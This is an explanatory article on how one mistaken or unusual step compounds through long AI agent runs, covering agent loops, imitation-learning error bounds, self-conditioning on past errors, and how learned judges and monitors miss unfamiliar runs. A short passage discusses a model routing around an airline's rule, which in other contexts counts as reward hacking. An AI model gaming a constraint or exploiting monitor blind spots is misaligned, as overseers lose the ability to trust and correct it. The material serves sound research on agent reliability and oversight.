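# How one unusual step can derail a long AI agent run and the monitoring of it

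## How an agent's past steps shape its next one

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, click through web pages, edit files or send messages. The model chooses each action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls this software the harness and uses "horizon" for the number of sequential decisions a task requires. Many tasks now require dozens or hundreds.

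Before each decision, the agent reads the record of its earlier ones. An odd or mistaken step therefore changes what the agent reads next, and often the files or web pages it is working on. The run may then reach situations that the agent's training rarely covered, and the systems monitoring it may be no better prepared for them. This can happen without any bad intentions, from something as small as a misplaced click. People who build and oversee agents want to know how such deviations spread, how they affect oversight, and what brings the agent back on course.

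### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a tool call or a final message to the user. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

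A step is one round of reasoning, action and returned observation. A run, or trajectory, is the whole ordered record of one attempt, from the instruction to the last action. The history is everything in the run so far.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. OpenAI's engineers chose this design for efficiency, because it lets the server reuse earlier computation. Even when a setting changes partway through a run, the harness adds a message about the change and leaves the earlier text alone. As a side effect, a false statement at step 3 is still in the prompt, word for word, at step 30 unless something removes it.

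Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the loop in symbols. Let $g$ be the goal, $o_0$ the first observation, and $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ the reasoning, action and observation at step $i$. Then the history after step $t$, and the choice of the next action, are

$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t)), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}).$$

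Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that turns a goal and a history into probabilities for the next action. Every earlier step appears to the right of the bar, so changing one may change the probabilities for every later action.

Some agents don't read their full history at every step. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) searched for small programs that keep only what the agent needs from one step to the next. In two text-based test environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, these programs cut the model's average input by up to 71% and 57%. The researchers detected no real difference in success (a rise of 1.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3), so much of the history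 was evidently unnecessary.

Errors can still carry over from one compact state to the next, because each state is a function of the previous state, the last action and the new observation. Chittepu and colleagues allowed only deterministic programs because random errors in one update could propagate after the agent had discarded the original record. Summaries carry a similar risk. A summary may drop an old mistake, but it may also keep the mistake and drop the evidence that would have exposed it.

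### The two parts of a situation

The model chooses an action based on text (or text and screenshots), but the action takes effect in an environment, such as a file system, browser, or customer database. An agent's situation therefore includes both the history it reads and the state of the environment, and the history may not match that state.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, separate the environment from the agent's history in their recovery system. Before each action, the system saves a checkpoint $(s_i, h_i)$, where $s_i$ is the state of the environment and $h_i$ is the history. They point out that a corrective note in the text does not repair a file the agent has already damaged. Restoring the file also does not settle which claims in the text are still true.

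According to Anthropic's documentation, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can rewind the code, the conversation, or both. If a user rewinds only the code, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist, while rewinding only the conversation leaves edits on disk that the model has no record of making. Rewinding both can still leave some edits in place, because Claude Code's checkpoints do not track files that the agent changed through shell commands.

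*Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from faults during agent training, divides the agent's environment into the files in a container, the processes running there, and the state of external systems. The system restores files, processes and the model's text from the same point in the run. Replaying the agent's actions instead would be unsafe, since many of them have a further effect when repeated. For example, repeating "add one item to the order" adds a second item.

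### A flight search goes astray

Duan and colleagues labelled 1,403 errors across 1,259 recorded runs in a dataset called ReInBench. In one run, an agent is looking for a flight on the airline Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens Delta's site at step 8 to resume the query.

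Step 3 is the first mistake, meaning the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time. In step 4, the agent types the departure airport, as it would in a good run after selecting the departure field. This goes wrong only because the cursor is in the wrong place. If the agent believed its selection had worked, the text part of its situation looked normal even though the environment was already in the wrong state.

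Step 5 starts with both errors in place, along with a new observation that gives the agent a chance to notice them. By step 8 the agent has repaired much of the environment, and the airline's site is open again. But the history before every later step still contains a stray selection, a misplaced airport code and a repair, none of which would appear in a clean run. These entries may do no harm, and may even serve as a reminder. Still, the agent at step 9 is not in the situation it would have reached by selecting the right field at step 3, and it has fewer steps left if the harness sets a limit.

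At step 8, the agent made a local recovery, meaning that it repaired one particular error. Task recovery would mean completing the flight search despite the mistake. Duan and colleagues distinguish the two, and their count of 725 recovered errors includes only local recoveries.

### Which situations training covers

How well an agent handles step 5 of a run depends partly on whether its training included similar situations. Two common training methods differ sharply in this respect.

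In behaviour cloning, which work on language models usually calls supervised fine-tuning, developers collect runs by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and train the new model to copy the expert's actions. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the objective as an average penalty, which training makes as small as possible. As a sum over situations $s$ and expert actions $a$, it is

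$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s} d_E(s) \sum_{a} \pi_E(a \mid s)\, \ell\big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert, $\pi_\theta$ the learner, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the learner gives the expert's action a lower probability. The term that matters here is $d_E$, the expert's state distribution: how often the expert reaches each possible situation, averaged over the steps of a run. The objective weights every situation by that frequency. If the expert never types an airport code into the address bar, then what to do afterwards has a weight of zero.

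In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a test or a grader scores the result, and training makes the actions in better-scoring attempts more likely. This data is on-policy, meaning it comes from situations that the model being trained reached by its own actions, so it includes the model's mistakes and what followed them. However, Li and colleagues note that a whole run typically gets a single score, which doesn't show which step deserved credit or blame. The model also sees only the situations its current policy reaches on the training tasks, and an unfamiliar website may be very different from those.

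A situation is off-distribution for an agent if it is rare or absent in the agent's training data. Covariate shift is the difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how an agent trained to imitate demonstrations causes this shift through its own errors. The errors compound and carry the agent towards states that were rare or absent in the demonstrations, where it has had little chance to learn the right action. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the run's length.

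*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a model trained to copy a teacher's play in a game, with each game state written out as a sentence. In fresh samples of the teacher's own play, 8.0% of sentences never occurred in the training data. The share of new sentences was 49.2% and 47.8% in two rounds of data collection with DAgger, a method that gathers states from the learner's play. A sentence counts as new even if it differs from the training data in only one small detail. The learner's wrong moves explain only part of the increase. When the model was too slow to decide, it also kept its previous action and drifted into positions the teacher never produced.

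For language agents, the evidence is less direct. Li and colleagues had a student model, trained to imitate a teacher, attempt 100 software tasks. They then compared the two models' word-by-word probabilities in the contexts the student reached. The reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the models agree, fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to about 0.126. The rise fits covariate shift, but ordinary overfitting could also cause it, and measurements taken only in contexts from the student's runs can't rule that out.

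*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it compares models in the same situations. The researchers trained four versions of one model and restarted each from the same 100 histories per benchmark, in which the original model had already made an error. From a clean start, the versions trained on the teacher's situations had beaten the version trained wholly on student material, but from the faulty histories that lead almost disappeared. The version trained on the student's situations with the teacher's answers recovered best. Training can apparently teach a model to do well from a clean start without teaching it to recover from errors.

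### Unusual steps, wrong steps and irreversible steps

An off-distribution step is unusual but not necessarily mistaken. A monitor that uses rarity as the test for error will raise false alarms about unusual steps that are correct and miss mistakes that look ordinary.

An unusual step can be right, and whether it is can depend on what the rule's author intended. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports a case from τ2-bench, a test in which the model plays an airline's service agent. A customer wants to change a basic economy booking, which the airline forbids, so the expected answer is a refusal. The model found that the policy lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights, so it upgraded the customer and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers had not anticipated the route. Anthropic considers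 the solution legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in ways its makers did not intend.

Other steps look normal but are wrong. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, with four billion parameters, on a teacher model's successful runs at repairing software. Before training, it submitted a patch in 52.1% of test runs and solved 11.2% of the tasks. After training, it submitted a patch in 97.6% of runs and solved 22.9% of the tasks, so about three in four runs ended with a patch that failed. The model had learned to finish far more reliably than it had learned to fix the bug. Because successful runs also end with submitting a patch, a check for unusual actions would not flag that step.

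Selecting the address bar halfway through filling out a flight form is presumably both unusual and wrong. Most people picture this kind of step when they imagine an agent derailing, and it is probably the easiest kind to spot.

Any of these can involve an irreversible action. Even a routine, correct email to a customer can't be unsent. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from its public interface, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made this estimate from calls viewed in isolation, some of which may have been simulated. At that rate, a run of a hundred calls would contain 0.8 irreversible actions on average, though in practice they must cluster in certain kinds of work. The timing of a mistake matters a great deal in a derailed run. The flight-search agent could reopen a web page, but an agent that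 acts on a similar misreading just before it sends an email can't take the email back.

### Judges and monitors have training data too

Developers rarely have time to read every run, so they hand much of the checking to other models. A judge is a language model that assesses a recorded run or its individual steps. A monitor scores a run in progress. Duan and colleagues write an error detector as a function $D(g, \tau_{\le t})$ that returns 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The detector takes the same goal and history as the agent's policy, so a deviation that changes what the agent reads also changes the detector's input.

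Many of these monitors learn from labelled runs, so they have their own training distributions. A run may resemble the agent's training data but not the monitor's, or the reverse. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a learned scorer that separates runs by their likely outcome. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.86 on runs from agents represented in its training. On runs from an unfamiliar agent, its average rose from 0.795 after training on one other model's runs to 0.835 after training on two. But on unfamiliar benchmarks, it did no better than an encoder with no such training, however many models' runs it had learned from.

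*TrajAD* (2026) reports more encouraging results on new domains. It trained a detector of faulty runs on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested it on tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. The detector's Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, was 83.09%, against 70.89% for a model without the training. On a stricter exact-match measure, which reflects whether the detector can locate the error, training raised the score from 11.48% to 38.25%. A detector trained on the new domain did better on both measures. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because predicting how a run will end is a different task from finding a fault in it. Both comparisons also vary the agent or the domain, so good scores in them do not guarantee good scores on another kind of novelty, in which a familiar agent departs from its usual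 behavior on a familiar task.

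## Why copying errors can grow with the square of a run's length

The simplest model of a long run treats each step as a separate gamble. If an agent gets any one step wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and a single wrong step ruins the run, then it completes a run of $T$ steps with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

At an error rate of 1% per step, an agent would complete about 90% of 10-step runs, 61% of 50-step runs and 37% of 100-step runs. To complete 90% of 100-step runs, it would need an error rate of about 0.1%.

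The formula is correct only if all steps are equally hard, errors are independent, and the agent cannot repair its errors. The flight-search agent's run did not meet the last two conditions, because its first error led to its second and it later repaired both.

Dependence between errors matters even when the average error rate stays the same. An agent with a 1% error rate per step makes, on average, one error for every two 50-step runs. If its errors come in groups of five, at most one run in ten contains any, compared with about four in ten if errors are independent. Grouping leaves more runs free of errors but puts many more errors in the runs that have them. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model", not a confirmed law. They cite studies in which failures cluster at particular stages, and in which runs tend to end either well or in collapse.

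### What a small copying error can cost

A better model must include what happens after the first mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) does this for behaviour cloning and shows that the performance gap between the copy and the expert can grow with the square of the run's length.

In the analysis, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert reaches. A developer could estimate it from demonstrations held back from training.

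The argument is easiest to follow if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Imagine the expert and the copy starting the same task, with the same luck in how the environment responds. Their runs are identical until the copy first chooses a different action. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the copy would err at step $t$ of an expert's run. The copy's first mistake then falls at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. From there on, accuracy in the expert's situations guarantees nothing, because the copy may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case it pays 1 for that step and 1 for every later step, or $T-t+1$ in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

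$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t .$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the right-hand side is $\varepsilon(1+2+\cdots+T) = \varepsilon T(T+1)/2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the bound is 12.75 bad steps. This is slightly pessimistic, because a run that has already gone wrong can't make its first mistake again. If a clean run goes wrong with probability exactly $\varepsilon$ at each step and never recovers, the expected number of bad steps is

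$$T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 10.9.

The theorem's bound is looser, at $T^2\varepsilon$, or 25 bad steps with these numbers, because it uses only the average error rate and not when the errors occur. An average of 1% over 50 steps could mean a 50% error rate at step 1 and perfect copying afterwards. Half of all runs would then fail from the start, and the average across all runs would be 25 bad steps. Two copies with the same measured accuracy can therefore differ by a factor of two or more in how many bad steps they take, depending on how early they err.

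Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that attains the quadratic rate. A learner predicts the next item in a sequence. In training it reads the correct previous item, but in use it reads its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

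For example, this formula fits the task of repeating the previous symbol when there are only two symbols. If the learner slips once, it keeps repeating the wrong symbol until a second slip corrects it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, it makes about 9.4 mistakes on average, compared with 0.5 if it always reads the correct symbol. An agent has the same problem if it copies an order number from its own last message instead of the customer's record.

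The number of bad steps grows quadratically while $\varepsilon T$ is small. After that, growth slows towards a straight line, since a run of 50 steps has at most 50 bad ones.

### Errors that the expert could undo

Suppose the agent still errs at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ of its steps, but each error leads to at most $u$ bad steps before the run is back on course. The expected number of bad steps is then at most $u\varepsilon T$. For $u = 3$ and $T = 50$, this bound is 1.5. The table compares this with permanent errors at the same 1% error rate.

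| Steps in the run | Chance of no error | Expected bad steps, permanent errors | Upper bound, permanent errors | Upper bound, three steps per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 82% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 61% | 10.9 | 12.75 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 37.2 | 50.5 | 3.0 |

Developers could get the same result through better accuracy alone, but the error rate would have to fall sharply. To bring the bound for permanent errors down to 1.5 bad steps at $T = 50$, they would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.12%. Matching the last column at $T = 100$ would require 0.06%. A lower error rate reduces the bound at every run length, but the bound still grows with the square of the length, rather than linearly, unless the agent can recover from its errors.

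Ross and colleagues measure recoverability with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action by the learner can add to the total cost if the expert takes over for the rest of the run. After a stray click in a flight form, an expert could click on the right field at the next step, so $u$ is small. After an email has gone to the wrong customer, $u$ may be as large as the cost of all the remaining steps.

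Their proof hands a run over to the learner one step at a time. It begins with a run that the expert controls from start to finish. The learner then takes the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls all $T$. Each handover changes the expected cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at the step in question, and then by at most $u$. Adding the $T$ changes gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon .$$

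Here, though, $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the situations the learner reaches, not those the expert reaches. A learner can be 99% accurate in the expert's situations and far less accurate in its own. After one mistake, it might keep choosing badly in unfamiliar situations, even though an expert would have recovered within three steps. Linear growth requires both a task in which an expert can recover quickly from errors and a learner that is accurate after making them.

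Unlike behaviour cloning, DAgger trains for the second requirement, by asking the expert what it would do in situations the learner has reached. Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds of this, some policy produced along the way has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner achieves on the situations collected. Their proof requires a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

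The situations the learner itself reaches may also be harder, so $\varepsilon_N$ may exceed the error rate on clean demonstrations. But with $u = 3$ and $T = 50$, $\varepsilon_N$ could rise to 8.5% before the linear bound matched the quadratic bound of 12.75 bad steps.

When errors are permanent, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training. The proof uses situations missing from the demonstrations, where the learner knows neither the right action nor what its actions would do. Growth can be even faster in robotic control, where error can compound exponentially with the length of the run, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026).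 Stability helps in control much as recoverability helps in the quadratic case. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the error from rounding continuous actions grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the policy is suitably smooth.

The handover argument applies to any policy, including one trained by reinforcement learning. If the learner chooses a different action from the expert's but one that is just as good, the disagreement adds nothing to the cost.

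### When cloning avoids the penalty

Most agent benchmarks count completed tasks rather than bad steps, and this alone removes one factor of $T$ from the bound. If the loss for a whole run is at most 1, the first mistake adds at most 1 whenever it happens, so the derivation above gives a bound of $\sum_t \varepsilon_t$, or $T\varepsilon$. With a 1% error rate per step and 50 steps, the extra chance of failure is at most 50%.

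Foster, Block and Misra removed the other factor in 2024, under certain conditions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate their theorem. The learner has $n$ complete runs by the expert and a set $\Pi$ of policies to choose from. It picks the one that gives the expert's actions the highest probability, which is the same as minimising the log loss, the sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over all steps. If $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

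$$D_H^2(P_{\pi}, P_{\pi_E}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$P_\pi$ is the distribution of whole runs under policy $\pi$, and $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The length of the run does not appear on the right-hand side. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$ and the expert is deterministic, the copy falls short of the expert by at most a constant times $R \cdot D_H^2$. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall may instead scale with the square root of $D_H^2$.

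This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given and asked how much damage it could do. The newer theorem also accounts for how the error rate depends on the data. Longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from, so if the same rule governs all of them, the error rate per step can fall as fast as the number of steps rises.

The bound depends heavily on the condition that one rule governs all the steps. If the learner had to pick a separate rule for each step, from $m$ candidates each time, there would be $m^T$ policies. The logarithm of that number is $T \log m$, which brings back the factor of $T$. If every step also had its own cost, $R$ would grow with $T$ as well, and the bound would again be quadratic. The 2020 lower bound and the 2024 theorem can therefore both be right.

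### When the learner can't match the expert, or the expert errs

The 2024 theorem also requires that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduce the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case where none does, called misspecification. They constructed cases in which the best available policy is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert in squared Hellinger distance, measured over whole runs, but log-loss training picks a policy whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 T$. If the best policy's squared distance is 0.001, the chosen policy's may be about 0.1 for a run of $T = 100$ decisions, ignoring constants.

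A modified log loss keeps this amplification to roughly a factor of $T$ in general, whereas ordinary log loss can do arbitrarily badly. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token or step can do better than order $T$. This limit also applies to the objectives of interactive methods such as DAgger. The data contain enough information to avoid the amplification, but the known method for extracting it is computationally impractical. For one simple class of sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues also showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to avoiding the amplification.

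Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, studied what a learner should do if it can't copy the expert everywhere. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and it can find out which ones are serious only by interacting with the environment. Practising from the expert's situations may not help much. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. They proved that it helps to also practise from situations that good policies within the learner's abilities would reach. For a small model copying a large one, this could mean practising a slower bug-finding method that the small model can carry through.

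Sriraman and colleagues raised a different objection, that cloning can fail even when the learner is capable enough. In their model, the demonstrator takes the right action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution, and the learner must match the expert without the noise. If the learner has only recorded runs, the number of demonstrations it needs grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. With 10% noise, that factor is about 190 for 50 steps and 38,000 for 100. Part of the reason is that only about one 50-step demonstration in 190 would be free of noise. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert about situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with $T$. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, their version of this method clearly beat cloning when the teacher was noisy and roughly matched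 it when the teacher was clean.

### Do language-model agents meet the conditions?

Agents trained by imitation meet some of the theorem's conditions. One network chooses the action at every step, and the usual loss is a log loss. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives the standard form for web agents, an average of $-\log \pi$ over the tokens of the teacher's response. This differs slightly from the theorem's sum because averaging gives a token less weight in a long response than in a short one. Many tasks, such as the software repairs on which Li and colleagues trained their agents, are also scored pass/fail, which puts a fixed limit on a run's total cost. An agent that places orders or sends messages can do separate harm at each step, so its total cost has no such limit.

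The assumption that the learner can represent the expert is more doubtful. Li and colleagues trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate a teacher with 30 billion. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to teach a much weaker model with 32 billion parameters. Rohatgi and colleagues name this kind of distillation as a likely source of misspecification, although a difference in size doesn't prove that the student can't reproduce the teacher's choices on a given set of tasks. Misspecification can't be the only problem, because training on the student's own outputs also beats cloning when teacher and student share an architecture, as Sriraman and colleagues point out.

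Teachers are usually noisy too. Developers often keep only the runs that pass a test, but a passing run can still contain bad steps. Lauffer and colleagues found that some passing runs damaged training, and they filtered out any run with the same action three times in a row or at least twenty consecutive file-reading commands. Their finding shows that a passing test is weak evidence of a clean demonstration, though it doesn't measure how noisy the teacher was, because the runs were at least partly the student's own work.

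The theorem also assumes that the agent is used on the same kind of task as in the demonstrations. Developers may instead train single skills and rely on the agent to chain them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) bounds the error of such chains by the error on single skills times a coverage factor, which grows when the agent often reaches situations that were rare in training. Even when training matches use perfectly, the factor equals the number of steps. If a situation comes up ten times as often in use as in training, the factor is at least ten times larger. The paper also proves that no bound can be independent of length in this setting.

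Two studies provide direct evidence that the situations drift. Lauffer and colleagues converted runs by students and experts into numerical representations and found that the two moved further apart as the runs went on. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the model being trained with the version that had generated its data, in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The mismatch per token stayed fairly stable, but the mismatch in the situations reached widened with length. Small differences multiply, so a probability ratio of 1.001 at each token becomes about 2.7 after a thousand tokens.

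The quadratic bound requires a widening gap, but a widening gap doesn't prove that the harm from errors grows quadratically. The agent may handle many unfamiliar situations correctly, and the errors it does make there may not matter to the task. Whether the harm grows that fast for a particular agent depends on how much its error rate rises after a mistake and how many steps it loses to a typical mistake. Its accuracy on clean demonstrations doesn't measure either of these.

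## How a deviation changes what the model reads and does next

An agent that has made one mistake may be more likely to make another. The formula $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) replaces that rate with a hazard, $\lambda_t(H_{t-1})$, the chance that a run fails at step $t$ given the history $H_{t-1}$ before it. Experiments are needed to measure how much the history matters, but this is hard because a single mistake changes several things at once. The Delta flight search shows five of these changes.

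| What can change | In the flight search | How an experiment could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | "SEA" is in the address bar and the departure field is empty | Restore the page, keep the history |
| Errors in the text | The history contains a stray selection and a misplaced code | Edit the history, keep the page |
| Beliefs | The agent may think it has filled in the departure field | Rewrite one conclusion in its reasoning |
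| Repetition | The agent may select the address bar again | Vary how often the history shows the same action |
| Length | The history is several steps longer than necessary | Add harmless text of the same length |

### Separating the text from the environment

Ordinary runs can't settle which of these does the damage, since a hard task produces both more errors and more failures. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) measures the share of a history that failed actions take up:

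$$\text{error token density} = \frac{\text{tokens in failed actions and the feedback on them}}{\text{tokens in the whole history}}.$$

The density is the share of the history's tokens taken up by failed commands and their error messages. For example, 1,000 such tokens in a 4,000-token history give a density of 0.25. To control for task difficulty, the researchers restarted agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, from the same environment state and with the same number of actions left. Only the histories differed. Agents did worse when the failures stayed in their histories, including in a comparison that controlled for the number of tokens added. So a failed action can hurt an agent's later performance even if it changed nothing in the environment.

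Many mistakes change the environment, and deleting them from the agent's history doesn't undo those changes. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varies the history and the environment separately, and its title states the main result. A likely reason is that an agent with a clean history has no cue to look for a file it damaged.

False beliefs can be harder to spot than failed commands because they come with no error message. *PAIR* (2026), which trains a model to score the steps of a run, builds faulty runs from several kinds of mistake. In one, the agent concludes that a call to another program succeeded although the response reported a failure. In another, it keeps using an old value after later evidence has contradicted it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such mistakes spread in data analysis. An agent leaves out a filter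 early on, and later steps reuse the resulting table as if it were correct. The final report can then be consistent throughout but wrong. Every step after the first mistake may follow logically from a false premise, so a rising count of failures doesn't necessarily mean the agent has become worse at its work.

### A task with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task that removes most of these complications. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the user supplies a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The model is given both the plan and the knowledge it needs, so it only has to carry out the steps, and it has no environment to damage.

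Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. The correct running totals are 88, 57 and −7. If the model answers 88, 67 and 3, it has made one mistake, at the second turn. The third total is also wrong, but the model correctly subtracted 64 from its previous answer. The researchers' measure of turn accuracy counts that update as correct, so it separates new mistakes from those carried forward.

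The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got no more than about 95.5% of turns right, well below Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first turn. Models got worse over time only when they had to keep a running total. They were almost perfect at lookups alone and at additions alone, so weak arithmetic doesn't explain the decline.

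The decline has two obvious explanations. The text gets longer, and it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with fabricated ones in the same format, at an error rate of their choosing. Write $A(1)$ for accuracy at the first turn and $A(100, e)$ for accuracy at turn 100 after a history with error rate $e$. The total loss then splits in two:

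$$A(1) - A(100,e) = \underbrace{\big[A(1) - A(100,0)\big]}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\big[A(100,0) - A(100,e)\big]}_{\text{past errors}}.$$

Past errors can't explain the loss in the length term, because every past answer there is correct. The error term compares two histories with the same number of turns and almost the same number of tokens, so its loss can't be due to length.

Both terms were positive. Earlier experiments had already shown that length alone does harm. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists some of them, including one in which extra whitespace was enough to lower performance. The new finding was the loss from past errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. Training teaches a language model to produce likely continuations, so a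 transcript full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

The use of artificial errors is a weak point of this design. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to correct artificial errors were much worse at correcting their own, even when the artificial errors included the same kinds of mistakes. A model might likewise react differently to its own arithmetic errors than to artificial ones.

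The task is also far simpler than an agent's usual work. For a rough check on realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read failures that another team had annotated and looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier outputs. They estimated that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general research questions) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do the task rather than because its history encourages it to.

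### Larger models and reasoning models

Length alone reduced accuracy much less in larger models. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if every earlier answer was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Reasoning before each answer also removed the effect of earlier errors. When Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to seek the right answer rather than the likely continuation. They also suggest that the model may have approached each turn afresh because the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Its reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

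Merely asking a model to think step by step did not have this effect. Gemma3 models prompted this way still made more mistakes after a faulty history. Their history had to include the earlier reasoning, including its errors, because the models stopped reasoning when earlier turns contained no reasoning.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that a thinking mode isn't a general cure. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table gives accuracy for four of the models on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

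| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost only a few points here, and GPT-5 had no measurable loss on some other problem sets. The smaller models lost many points. One of them was a Qwen3 model that had been protected by its thinking mode in the running-total task.

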